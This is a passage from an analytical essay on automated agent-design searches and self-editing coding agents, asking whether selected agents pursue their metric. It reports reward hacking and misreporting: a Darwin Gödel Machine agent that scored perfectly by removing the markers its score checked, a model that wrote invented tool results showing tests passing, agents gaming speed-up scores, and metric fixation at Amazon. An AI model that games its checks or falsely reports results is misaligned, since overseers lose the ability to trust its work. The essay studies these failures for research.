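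AFlow's log of the MATH run shows that a change can survive with little evidence that it helps. Three times, the optimizing model started from the round 2 workflow and added an Ensemble step, describing the change in much the same way each time. The score rose by 0.3 points once, fell by 5.2 points once and stayed the same once. AFlow recorded the rise as a success, and the best workflow in the published log descends from that version. The logged scores are consistent with 119 problems run five times each. If so, the rise came from 2 more correct answers out of 595.

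Descriptions of a workflow's parts can also be misleading. In another workflow for MBPP, the model writes extra test cases, which Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of generating and executing tests. But the published code can't run these tests. It adds them to the text of the problem, while the function that runs tests receives only the solution and its function name. The extra tests can only influence the model when it rereads the problem after a failure.

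An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence that choosing among several answers is useful. They reran AFlow on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, without its ready-made operators. The search then produced its own version of the Ensemble step, which solved each problem in three ways and used a call to compare the solutions. The resulting program scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% when the search had the operators. But the experiment removed materials from the search, so it doesn't measure what each part contributes to a finished program.

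### Choosing among answers at run time

Some of these workflows optimize, though none of them pursues G. The ARC agent writes several programs and ranks them by how many examples they get right, which is a small search with an explicit objective. This comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer, with both the search and the objective in plain code. The optimization is weak because choosing one of five candidates amounts to at most 2.3 bits.

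What such a step steers by depends on what its check measures:

| Run-time check | What it measures | Relation to the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on a benchmark test case (MBPP workflow) | Whether the code passes that test | Probably part of the metric |
| Counting correct examples (ARC agent) | Fit to the examples | Proxy |
| Majority vote among several answers | Agreement between answers | Proxy |
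| The model picks the best answer (Ensemble) | How good each answer looks to the model | A model's opinion |
| A critic ends revision when it finds the answer correct | The critic's confidence | A model's opinion |

The MBPP workflow comes closest to pursuing its metric. MBPP has no separate public tests, so Zhang and colleagues let the Test operator use the first test case of each problem. The metric depends on whether the returned code passes the problem's tests, so the operator's check probably overlaps with the metric. If someone changed that test case, the workflow would reject code that failed the new version and have the model rewrite it. In this respect it behaves like the depot's current-rule team. But it responds only to changes in the test it can run, and a user outside the benchmark may have no test to supply.

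The ARC agent's check is a proxy because a program can reproduce the example outputs without implementing the rule. It could store the three output grids and return the one paired with each input. That program would pass the check but fail on the new grid, which is the only one scored.

How close a model's opinion is to the metric depends on the metric. Zhang and colleagues also applied AFlow to open-ended tasks such as writing a novel, using GPT-4o's grade of the results as G. On those tasks, a run-time critic that graded similarly to GPT-4o would measure something close to the metric.

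### Best of n with an imperfect checker

A small calculation shows how much the quality of the check matters. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and a workflow collects n independent attempts and returns the one its checker prefers. A perfect checker always recognises a correct program, so the workflow succeeds unless all n attempts are wrong:

1 − 0.7ⁿ

A lenient checker passes every correct program but also one in five wrong ones, and the workflow returns a random program that passed. An attempt passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a program that passed is correct with probability 0.3/0.44, or about 68%. The workflow therefore succeeds with probability

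(1 − 0.56ⁿ) × 0.3/0.44

A third checker gives scores. It ranks correct programs above ordinary wrong ones, but 1% of attempts are cheats that exploit the checker, and these score highest of all. The workflow then succeeds only if there are no cheats among its attempts and at least one correct program:

0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ

| Attempts (n) | Perfect checker | Lenient checker | Checker that overrates cheats |
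|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| 5 | 83% | 64% | 79% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 88% |
| 100 | 100% | 68% | 37% |

Extra attempts soon stop helping with the lenient checker. With the checker that overrates cheats, they help at first but eventually make results worse, because a large enough sample will almost certainly contain a cheat. The published workflows choose among three to five answers, so extra attempts are more likely to stop helping them than to make their results worse. Revising code until it passes is riskier, because the model can see which test it failed and write code to fit that test, which may raise the share of cheats well above 1%.

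Searching for a workflow is a best-of-n selection with an imperfect checker, since the search picks the best of 20 or 30 programs by their scores on a limited set of problems. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) reports that the best agents from one version of Meta Agent Search averaged 60.3% on the questions used to select them and 55.2% on new ones. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but some drop is to be expected when a search picks agents whose scores were partly due to luck.

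### Transfer to other tasks and models

Rules found on one task sometimes work on others. Hu and colleagues tested their best agents for a multilingual maths benchmark on other tasks, without a new search. On GSM8K the top agent scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On reading comprehension it scored 70.4 against 65.8. It had no advantage on a broad test of knowledge (62.4% against 65.9%) or on graduate-level science (28.6% against 31.6%). Checking and revising answers helps with many kinds of problem, but it can't supply facts that the model doesn't have. These results can be explained without assuming that the agent pursues its score on maths or on anything else.

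Workflows also depend on the model they were selected with. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-3.5, the agent that had been best on ARC solved 38.7% of the puzzles, slightly fewer than a simple hand-designed agent that criticises and revises its own answer (39.3%). The agent that had been third-best, which had simpler feedback and more refinement, solved 48.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 needed the elaborate feedback because it was poor at judging answers. If so, the experts were useful, but only for a weak model. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on a coding benchmark. A workflow that AFlow had found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% with that model but 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the 91.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored with a plain method that samples several answers and combines them.

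### Does the search learn from its own discoveries?

Hu and colleagues' account of the ARC run suggests that each discovery helps the meta agent make the next one. El and colleagues tested this on four other benchmarks by changing what the meta agent could see. In one version it saw the whole archive, as in the original system. In another it saw only the seven hand-designed agents it started with, so it couldn't build on earlier discoveries. In an evolutionary version it saw the seven best agents so far. The table shows how well the best agent from each version did on new questions, averaged over the four benchmarks and three runs.

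| What the meta agent saw | Average score of the best agent |
|---|---|
| (Best hand-designed agent, for comparison) | 49.0 |
| Whole archive | 52.2 |
| Hand-designed agents only | 55.9 |
| Seven best agents so far | 55.2 |

The search did worse when it used the whole archive than when it ignored it. On these benchmarks, the original search therefore worked more like sampling many designs from GPT-4's existing ideas and keeping the best than like cumulative evolution. This makes Davis's guess about where the ARC experts came from more plausible. The differences are uncertain because there were only three runs, and El and colleagues did not repeat the ARC experiment, where discoveries may have built on one another more.

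The agents also tended to succeed on the same questions, so deploying several together would add less than if they succeeded on different ones. The search usually did not pay for itself either. El and colleagues compared the searched agents with the hand-designed ones on total cost per correct answer, including the cost of both designing and running them. The searched agents became cheaper after about 15,000 questions on two of the four benchmarks and never became cheaper on the other two.

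### Newer search systems

Later systems have tried to search more efficiently. *JudgeFlow* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same objective as AFlow, to find the workflow with the highest expected score, but adds a language model as a judge. The judge reads the record of each failed run and ranks the workflow's blocks by how much they contributed to the failure. The search then changes, removes or adds to the block with the most blame overall. This should help it find harmful parts, but a useless, harmless part will receive little blame and so can stay in the workflow.

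Ma and colleagues compared several systems on four maths and coding benchmarks, all with GPT-4o-mini. JudgeFlow averaged about 82%, AFlow 78.7% and a single direct call 74.3%. Meta Agent Search averaged 73.2%, slightly below the direct call. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and these figures don't show how much a searched workflow would improve a much stronger model's results.

JudgeFlow's judge, like G, is at work only during the search. *HierFlow*, from July 2026, changes this arrangement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HierFlow*, object that a search carried out in advance yields one workflow for a whole set of tasks, which often fails on unfamiliar ones. Their system searches at run time, for every query q separately. They write the goal as

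w*(q) = argmax J(w, q), over all workflows w,

where J is an evaluator. HierFlow first proposes several ways of dividing the query into subtasks and picks the one that rates highest. For some subtasks it then searches for a good piece of code, choosing which candidate to modify with AFlow's selection formula. If a subtask fails, the system can revise the division and continue from there.

HierFlow compares possible workflows while it works and chooses those that rate highly, so the argmax has moved into the finished system. This makes HierFlow much closer to an inner optimizer than a fixed AFlow program is, and its search space includes its own organization. But it can't use the benchmark's metric as J, because it doesn't have the correct answer at run time. It rates a division into subtasks mainly by a language model's scores for coverage, soundness and ease of search, together with a measure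 of the complexity of the dependencies between subtasks. It runs each piece of code on mock inputs to check that it executes, and a language model then scores the code's quality.

HierFlow thus pursues its evaluator's approval, which is mostly a model's opinion under the earlier classification. It would still choose the workflows its evaluator rates highly if the benchmark's scoring changed, but new instructions for the evaluator would change its choices on the next query, without a new search first. Comparing more candidates also makes the evaluator's errors matter more, as it did with the checker that overrates cheats.

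## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

AFlow searches for at most 20 rounds and outputs a fixed workflow. Other systems are coding agents that edit their own source code. The program produced in one round helps write the candidates for the next, which makes the artifact harder to separate from the outer process.

The idea goes back to the *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Practical programs can almost never supply such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. (Jenny Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang of AFlow.)

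### An archive of self-editing agents

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a body of Python code around a language model whose weights never change. The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, worded as a request to a software engineer.
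3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. If it can, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

The system picks agent i with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n_i)

where α_i is the share of tasks the agent solved and n_i is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the system still picks it about half as often.

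In the paper's pseudocode, a parent agent p edits its own code to produce a child c, written c ← p.modify(p). For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent, g₀, makes every edit, written c ← g₀.modify(p). The table shows the best scores after 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which consists of real issues from Python projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

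| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Agents selected for solving coding tasks apparently also became better at editing agents, which makes sense because editing an agent is a coding task. But the evidence is thin, because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

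The best SWE-bench agent could view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. Its evolved code also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solve 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% using the original code. The best Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, transferred less well, scoring 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with 32.0% for the first agent.

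The agents can edit their own code, but they can't change the archive or the rule for picking parents. An agent working on a benchmark task receives a problem and some code, but no score. It gets information about the metric only when it edits itself, through a request that o1 wrote after reading about the agent's failures. On SWE-bench, o1 also saw the benchmark's private tests, which could have led it to request hard-coded answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found none.

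### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the loop to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, its output showed six tests passing when it had run none.

The researchers gave each new agent three tasks and scored each task from 0 to 2. An agent earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second if it had also used tools in every call to the model. The agent's code inserted markers whenever it really used a tool, and the scoring function detected inventions by checking whether the model's own text imitated those markers.

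The loop ran for 150 rounds. The agent numbered node 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the score. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried fixes, such as removing invented calls from the output. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits because it no longer produced the markers that the score relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This was specification gaming, because the fault remained.

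The finished agent, node 114, probably does not pursue the score. It merely lacks the markers, and would still lack them if the researchers changed the scoring function to penalize their absence. The selection rule favoured high scores, but it would have kept the edit whether the models behind it had meant to game the score or had found a way to do so by accident.

The models that proposed and wrote the edit worked from evaluation logs, and the researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agent while it modified itself. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they give no figures. Selection favours a high score in either case, so if the gaming edits had all been lucky accidents, hiding the functions should have made little difference. The models probably used information about the metric in at least some of those edits, which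 suggests that they were pursuing it during editing. This doesn't show that they pursued the score for its own sake, since a model aiming only to finish its assigned improvement could have used the same information.

Node 114 could also become a parent and write the next edit. The same program might then pursue the score while editing its own code but not while fixing a user's bug. Any claim that a self-editing agent pursues the score therefore has to specify the task as well as the version.

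### A search program for the Game of 24

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, let an agent rewrite more of the improvement process itself. They describe an ordinary search as a fixed learning rule I that updates a task-solving program π according to its score r:

π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)

In the Gödel Agent, the rule can rewrite itself along with the program, guided by a goal g stated in a prompt:

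(π_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)

GPT-4o rewrites the agent's code. It can read the running code in memory, replace parts of it, and test the task-solving program on validation problems to get a score. Its prompt includes an instruction to keep improving at the tasks. The editing part of the agent therefore receives both the score and an instruction to raise it, much as the sorter in the depot's current-rule team had the notice.

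Letting an agent rewrite its own code this freely is risky. In 100 trials on a maths benchmark, 4% ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code, and 14% ended with a program worse than the initial one. The agent can also raise its score for reasons that have little to do with its design. In the main experiments the finished programs ran on GPT-3.5 and scored 64.2% in maths. Without that restriction the score was 90.6%, and Yin and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the agent getting help from stronger models. The metric counted correct answers regardless of which model produced them.

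Yin and colleagues also tried the agent on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The agent started with a program that asked a language model to solve each puzzle. After six failed attempts to improve the program, the agent replaced the model calls with a search algorithm and reached 100%. In several other runs it kept the model calls and improved them, mostly by checking answers with code and retrying. The same outer process with the same metric could therefore produce an explicit search in one run and a set of prompts in another.

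The search program applies an operation to two of the numbers and puts the result back with the others. It repeats this until one number remains, and accepts that number if it is within 0.000001 of 24. If not, it goes back and tries a different step. There are 48 possible first steps (12 ordered pairs times 4 operations), 24 second steps and 8 third steps, which makes 9,216 sequences. The published code needlessly repeats the whole search for each of the 24 orderings of the four numbers.

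This program fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer better than the Sokoban network does, because its objective, making 24, is a line of code that anyone can read. This objective differs from the metric, which was the share of puzzles solved. If the rules changed so that players had to make 25, the program would still search for 24, like the depot's stored-rule team after someone swapped the docks. The Gödel Agent around it, if still running, could read the lower scores and rewrite the program.

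The objective also leaves out the form of the answer. The published code returns a series of calculation steps instead of one formula, so the perfect score must have come from a grader that accepts steps or from slightly different code.

Selection probably contributed little to the discovery of exhaustive search, a standard solution to this puzzle that GPT-4o had presumably encountered in training. The method did not have to emerge from thousands of small changes, as the Sokoban network's search did.

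### Selecting an optimizer on a hidden grade

The agent in Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, was an optimizer from the start. Given some code and a way to score it, the agent writes variants, tests them and builds on the best. An outer loop called AIDE² rewrites the agent itself and selects among the versions by a grade

g(a) = (1/T) Σ_t r_priv(x̂_t)

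where x̂_t is the solution that agent a returns for task t, T is the number of tasks, and r_priv scores the solution on held-out data. The agent sees only a public score for each task, so it can't optimize g directly.

In eight days the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The best evolved agent, AIDE₈₅, divides its attempts among five strategies and shifts towards those that have produced high public scores. At run time it therefore pursues the public score, which is a different metric from the grade used to select it. If someone changed a task's public scoring, AIDE₈₅ would follow the new score.

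The hidden grade has nevertheless influenced AIDE₈₅'s code. Whenever the agent asks its model for code, the prompt now warns that held-out data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. This warning is a fixed sentence that would stay in the prompt if the hidden scoring ended, so it is not a belief about the metric, although it resembles one. Another addition was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that scored high by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed their held-out runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

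AIDE₈₅ also games its scores less than the first agent did. The researchers asked both to speed up small programs for graphics chips, a kind of task the outer loop had never used. They then checked whether gains measured in isolation survived when the programs ran as part of a larger training job. By this test, the first agent gamed the score in about 21 of 38 cases (55%) and AIDE₈₅ in about 12 (32%). Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites were responsible. Selection on held-out data may have favoured agents that rely less on the visible score, whereas node 114 had gamed the score used to select it.

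They also point to a scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. The system fixed this fault instead of exploiting it. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the fix protects the agent's own grade, so a system optimizing only for a high grade could have made it too.

The production agent proposed every rewrite in this run, so AIDE₈₅ did not write its own improvements. When the researchers instead used an earlier evolved version as the editor, three runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the production agent. With so few runs, they could not tell whether evolution had made the agent a better editor.

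### Metric fixation at Amazon

Research agents can also work towards a metric they always see. In AutoResearch, a short script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a language model repeatedly edits a program that trains another model and keeps the edits that improve a metric. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of applying this method to two parts of Amazon's book recommendations.

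In one part, the agent had to improve a model that sorts millions of books into clusters at several levels, from broad to narrow. The main metric was *weighted coherence*,

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where each L is the average similarity between books in the same cluster at that level. The agent raised it from 0.348 to 0.735, with some changes of direction from the researchers. Along the way it found that coherence rises if the model simply makes more and smaller clusters. Many of the deeper clusters then held a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing.

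The researchers responded by limiting the number of levels and adding measures of genre purity and cluster size. None of the 15 runs met the targets for coherence, purity and size together. Chandran and colleagues call this behaviour *metric fixation*, meaning that the agent worked to improve the metric without checking whether the metric was right or the targets achievable.

One would expect an agent pursuing a metric to behave this way, but the behavior is weak evidence about what the agent was able to question. The researchers had deliberately prevented it from changing the evaluation, and they don't report asking for its opinion. They also concluded that the three targets conflict, in which case failing to meet them all was not the agent's fault. The agent was also not very efficient, since it tested training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions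 said that this failed.

The agent on the other part of the project improved the system's coverage of books, which no metric rewarded. The existing system relied on purchase records, so it covered only about 17% of the books. While testing an unrelated change, the agent noticed the gap and added a fallback that uses a book's text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Its metric measured how often the system's six suggestions included a customer's next purchase, and Chandran and colleagues say that coverage trades off against this metric. The agent could see statistics on coverage, and the model inside it had presumably learned that a recommendation system should cover its catalogue. The metric in an agent's instructions therefore need not be the only thing that steers it.

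Chandran and colleagues say that this second agent could not show metric fixation because it had only one metric. This follows from their definition of fixation, which requires competing criteria. Fixation in the ordinary sense is harder to notice with a single metric, because there is no other number that could get worse.

### If the search never stops

The description of a finished agent as a set of selected heuristics applies to one version, examined after the loop has stopped. But developers may keep the loop running while people use the agent. If the metric then changes, the loop will start to produce versions that do well on the new one. Over a few months, users will see a system that adapts to its metric and finds ways around obstacles. On this view, it makes little difference that no single version pursues the metric.

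The argument also applies to the people who build AI systems. Researchers who develop reinforcement learning methods want their systems to earn high reward, and they want methods that use less data and computing power and work on many tasks. When a policy earns too little reward, they change the network, the data or the algorithm and train again. So the developers are capable optimizers of reward even if the trained policy doesn't pursue it. Their aims may also affect what kind of policy they get, because a team competing for the highest reward in many environments has more reason to look for methods that produce real reward maximizers than a team that just needs a trained network to study.

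This argument is correct about the loop. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an agent together with the process that keeps recreating it can count as an agent even when the frozen version does not. An owner shouldn't be reassured just because the current version contains no score. If Zhang and colleagues had fixed the flaw that node 114 exploited and let the search continue, later edits could have found another. The longer a loop runs without supervision, the more its results depend on flaws in the metric.

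A loop can improve a metric without each version pursuing that metric while it is in use. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents on SWE-bench, or roughly four hours per agent. AIDE² tried 21 rewrites between its last two accepted ones. If the metric changes before a new version is accepted, the version in use can respond only as its code, model and inputs allow. The Game of 24 program would keep looking for 24, while AIDE₈₅ would follow a new public score immediately. Both could be part of loops that adapt equally well, so an owner can't tell from the loop how the current version will respond. An owner also can't tell whether a version would try to protect its score or resist replacement, because a loop could improve a metric for years through versions that do neither.

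Counting the developers as part of the system also makes it less clear that the system pursues one fixed metric. When selecting for coherence produced useless clusters, the researchers at Amazon added other measures, and they later changed the data the model worked from. They treated the metric as a rough measure of what they wanted. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no step for revising its metric, since its agents can't change the benchmark or the selection rule. Left alone, it would keep selecting for the same score even if the score stopped measuring anything useful.

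## An orchestrator trained over frozen sub-agents

A search loop can keep improving a group even if no version of the group pursues anything. Joint training changes the members themselves and can train all of them on the same reward, which supports a stronger claim. On this view, the group is a single agent spread over several models, and it pursues its reward as much as any single trained agent does.

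### One policy in several parts

Suppose a team has n members. Member i has weights θ_i and chooses action a_i after observing o_i. All of them learn from one return R, and training tries to raise its average:

J(θ₁, …, θₙ) = E[R]

If the members choose separately, the probability of their joint action is a product:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | o₁, …, oₙ) = π_θ₁(a₁ | o₁) × … × π_θₙ(aₙ | oₙ)

This is a single policy whose weights are split among n members. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so one policy-gradient step on all the weights equals n separate steps, one per member, that use the same R. Because the members share R, none can gain at another's expense, which was Gardner and Grafen's condition for treating a group as an adapted unit. If training reached the highest possible J, the team would do as well on the training tasks as a single reward-maximizing agent that had designed every member's rule.

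The argument is valid, but real training may not reach that optimum. In the depot, let the sorter send 1 with probability p for a red label and q for a blank one. Let the carrier choose dock 1 with probability a after a 1 and b after a 0. The expected score is then

J = 50 + 50(p − q)(a − b)

If the carrier ignores its messages, a equals b and the sorter can't change the score. If the sorter also ignores its labels, neither can raise the score by changing alone, and the slope of J is zero in every direction. The team scores 50, and exact gradient steps would leave it there, even though two perfect teams exist. Random variation in training would probably get such a small team unstuck, but larger teams have many more ways to get stuck.

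J also averages only over the training tasks, so even a team with the highest possible J may do anything on parcels unlike those it was trained on. J depends only on behaviour, so the depot's lookup team and its current-rule team both maximise it.

The argument is much stronger if the scoring rule varies during training and the members can read the current version. Only a team that follows the rule can then reach the optimum, so a perfectly trained team would pursue the metric, at least for the kinds of rule it met in training. Language models partly meet this condition, because they can learn from the wording of each task what would count as a good answer, though usually not what else the trainer rewards.

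### Training only the orchestrator

Agent Swarm, a feature of the Kimi K2.5 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good test of how much of this argument applies in practice. An *orchestrator* divides a task among sub-agents that it creates. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it has two tools for this. One creates a sub-agent with a name and a system prompt describing its role, and the other sends the sub-agent a task. The sub-agent works with its own search and browsing tools and returns a single message. The orchestrator can also search, browse and run code itself.

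Moonshot's method, *parallel-agent reinforcement learning* (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in the model's training, and the algorithm treats their messages as observations, like the results of a web search. Moonshot began with small sub-agents to save computing power and later switched to larger ones.

The report gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. Training everything together can be unstable, and it is hard to tell from the final result which agents deserve credit. The orchestrator can reach a correct answer despite a sub-agent's mistake if it notices the mistake, and it can still get the answer wrong with good information from the sub-agents.

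Freezing the sub-agents also removes most of the premise of the single-policy argument. The return is now J(θ_orchestrator), and the other members are part of the environment. At best, the argument shows that the orchestrator is a reward-maximizing agent that uses other models as tools. The sub-agents may have tendencies from earlier training, but training the orchestrator gives them no common aim.

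### What the extra rewards can select

For a task x and a solution y, the orchestrator's reward is

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the swarm did the task. r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks they complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only r_perf counts by the end. The report doesn't give the starting values of λ₁ and λ₂.

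Each extra term guards against a failure. In *serial collapse*, the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another, even though it could delegate. r_parallel discourages this but can encourage *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. r_finish is meant to reduce the reward for doing so.

Selecting on a score can favor either failure, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ both start at 0.2, r_parallel is 1 for any orchestrator that creates ten sub-agents, and r_perf is the chance of success.

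| What the orchestrator does | Chance of success | Reward early in training | Reward once λ₁ and λ₂ are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Creates ten sub-agents that finish nothing | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Gives ten sub-agents trivial tasks, which they finish | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task properly, but clumsily | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Divides the task properly, with practice | 75% | 1.15 | 0.75 |

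With r_perf alone, an orchestrator early in training earns 0.50 for trying to divide the task and 0.60 for working alone. Training then discourages delegation before the orchestrator becomes good at it, so it never earns the 0.75 available for delegating well. Adding only r_parallel would raise the reward for clumsy division to 0.70, but creating sub-agents that finish nothing would earn 0.80. With both terms, clumsy division earns more than creating idle sub-agents but still less than assigning trivial tasks. Moonshot writes that r_finish "enforces feasibility", but trivial tasks are also feasible, so r_finish doesn't rule them out. Phasing out the extra terms removes the reward for trivial tasks without penalizing them.

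Moonshot calls spurious parallelism reward hacking. In Turner's terms, it is specification gaming, and training could reinforce it even in an orchestrator that had no representation of r_parallel. Serial collapse is even less likely to reflect a pursuit of reward, since the orchestrator receives less reward than it could have.

The other pressure towards delegation comes from how Moonshot counts time. A run consists of stages t = 1, …, T, and in each stage the orchestrator either acts itself or starts a group of sub-agents that work in parallel. The *critical steps* are

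CriticalSteps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by sub-agent i. Only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to plan, one to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 20 steps, and one to write the answer. The run has 45 steps in total but only 23 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 10 steps would lower the critical steps to 15.

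Moonshot limited critical steps during training and wrote tasks that are hard to finish within the limit one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources. The training prompts included no instruction to work in parallel. But in the example, a fourth sub-agent that spent five steps on something useless would leave the critical steps at 23. The measure rewards dividing work well but barely penalizes waste, so some pointless delegation could survive training.

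### Where the gains come from

*Kimi K2.5* uses three benchmarks to compare the swarm with the same model working alone. BrowseComp involves finding facts that are hard to find on the web, WideSearch involves collecting many items from many sources, and Moonshot's own benchmark consists of large jobs such as reading over 100 documents.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 alone, discarding old context | Agent Swarm |
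|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

The swarm gained 17.8 points on BrowseComp, but a single agent gained 14.3 just by discarding its history whenever its context filled up. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore come from giving each sub-agent a fresh context. Moonshot describes the swarm partly as a way to manage context.

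On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with larger savings at higher accuracy. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, expresses the same saving in critical steps and also reports an 80% cut in total running time in internal evaluations. All the figures are the company's own. They also don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of giving it sub-agents, because the report has no results for an untrained orchestrator with the same tools. Training accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel rose together, but for part of that time r_parallel directly rewarded running more agents in parallel.

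K2.5 could direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps. K2.6 raised those limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. It also steps in when a sub-agent fails or gets stuck, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* page gives the same limits for a swarm running on its K3 model and still lists PARL as the training method.

When the orchestrator steps in for a stuck sub-agent, it seems to be working towards a result. This behaviour would fit an orchestrator pursuing its score, aiming to complete the task, or following a learned rule for stuck sub-agents.

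The orchestrator's instructions may also explain why it delegates. In Moonshot's evaluations, the system prompt included an instruction to work quickly and efficiently, and the description of the tool for assigning tasks recommended launching several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance". In one published example, a user asked for a web page about 32 videos of a computer game, 24 hours of footage in all, and the orchestrator created one sub-agent per video. In its written reasoning, it cited a file with instructions to use parallel sub-agents for large videos. It may have delegated because of those instructions, in which case the example is not evidence of a trained habit or of metric pursuit.

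### Training designer and executor together

*MetaAgent-X* (2026) fits the single-policy argument better. A *designer* reads a problem and writes a short Python program that sets up a team for it, and *executors* play the roles. The designer and the executors both learn from the result. *MetaAgent-X* argues that freezing the executors limits what a designer can achieve. In the extreme case given by the depot's formula, every sorter is equally useless if the carrier ignores messages.

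In the main experiments, one language model plays all the roles, with different prompts. θ₁ to θₙ are therefore the same weights, so the group is literally a single policy.

The researchers assign credit with a two-level tree. For each training problem, the designer writes M = 4 designs, and the executors run each design N = 4 times, which makes 16 runs. A run earns 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.4 times a score for format. A design's reward is the average over its four runs:

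R̄_i = (1/N) Σ_j R(e_ij, d_i)

Training then compares the four designs with one another. Each design's *advantage*, which takes the place of the raw reward in the update, is

A_i = (R̄_i − mean of the four) / (standard deviation of the four)

The executors' advantages are calculated the same way, but over the individual runs for that problem, and every agent in a run gets that run's reward. Suppose, ignoring format, that the four designs succeed in 4, 2, 1 and 1 of their runs. Their averages are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives the designs advantages of about 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Half of the 16 runs succeeded, so if all the teams are the same size, every executor in a successful run gets +1 and every executor in a failed run gets −1.

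The format score also requires agents to mark off a short message for their teammates. Without this requirement, according to the paper, they tend to pass on everything they have written. The trained model probably keeps its messages short even when no one scores them, which would make brevity a selected heuristic, like the short answers in AFlow's HotpotQA workflow.

When the researchers updated both roles at once, reward rose quickly, then collapsed, and the model ended up repeating meaningless tokens until it ran out of space. They instead alternated between training the executors for 30 steps and the designer for 30. When they switched after every step, training collapsed again after about 150 steps.

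| Training schedule | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles at once | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Designer only | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Executors only | 39.6% | 30.7% |
| Alternating every 30 steps | 44.8% | 32.0% |

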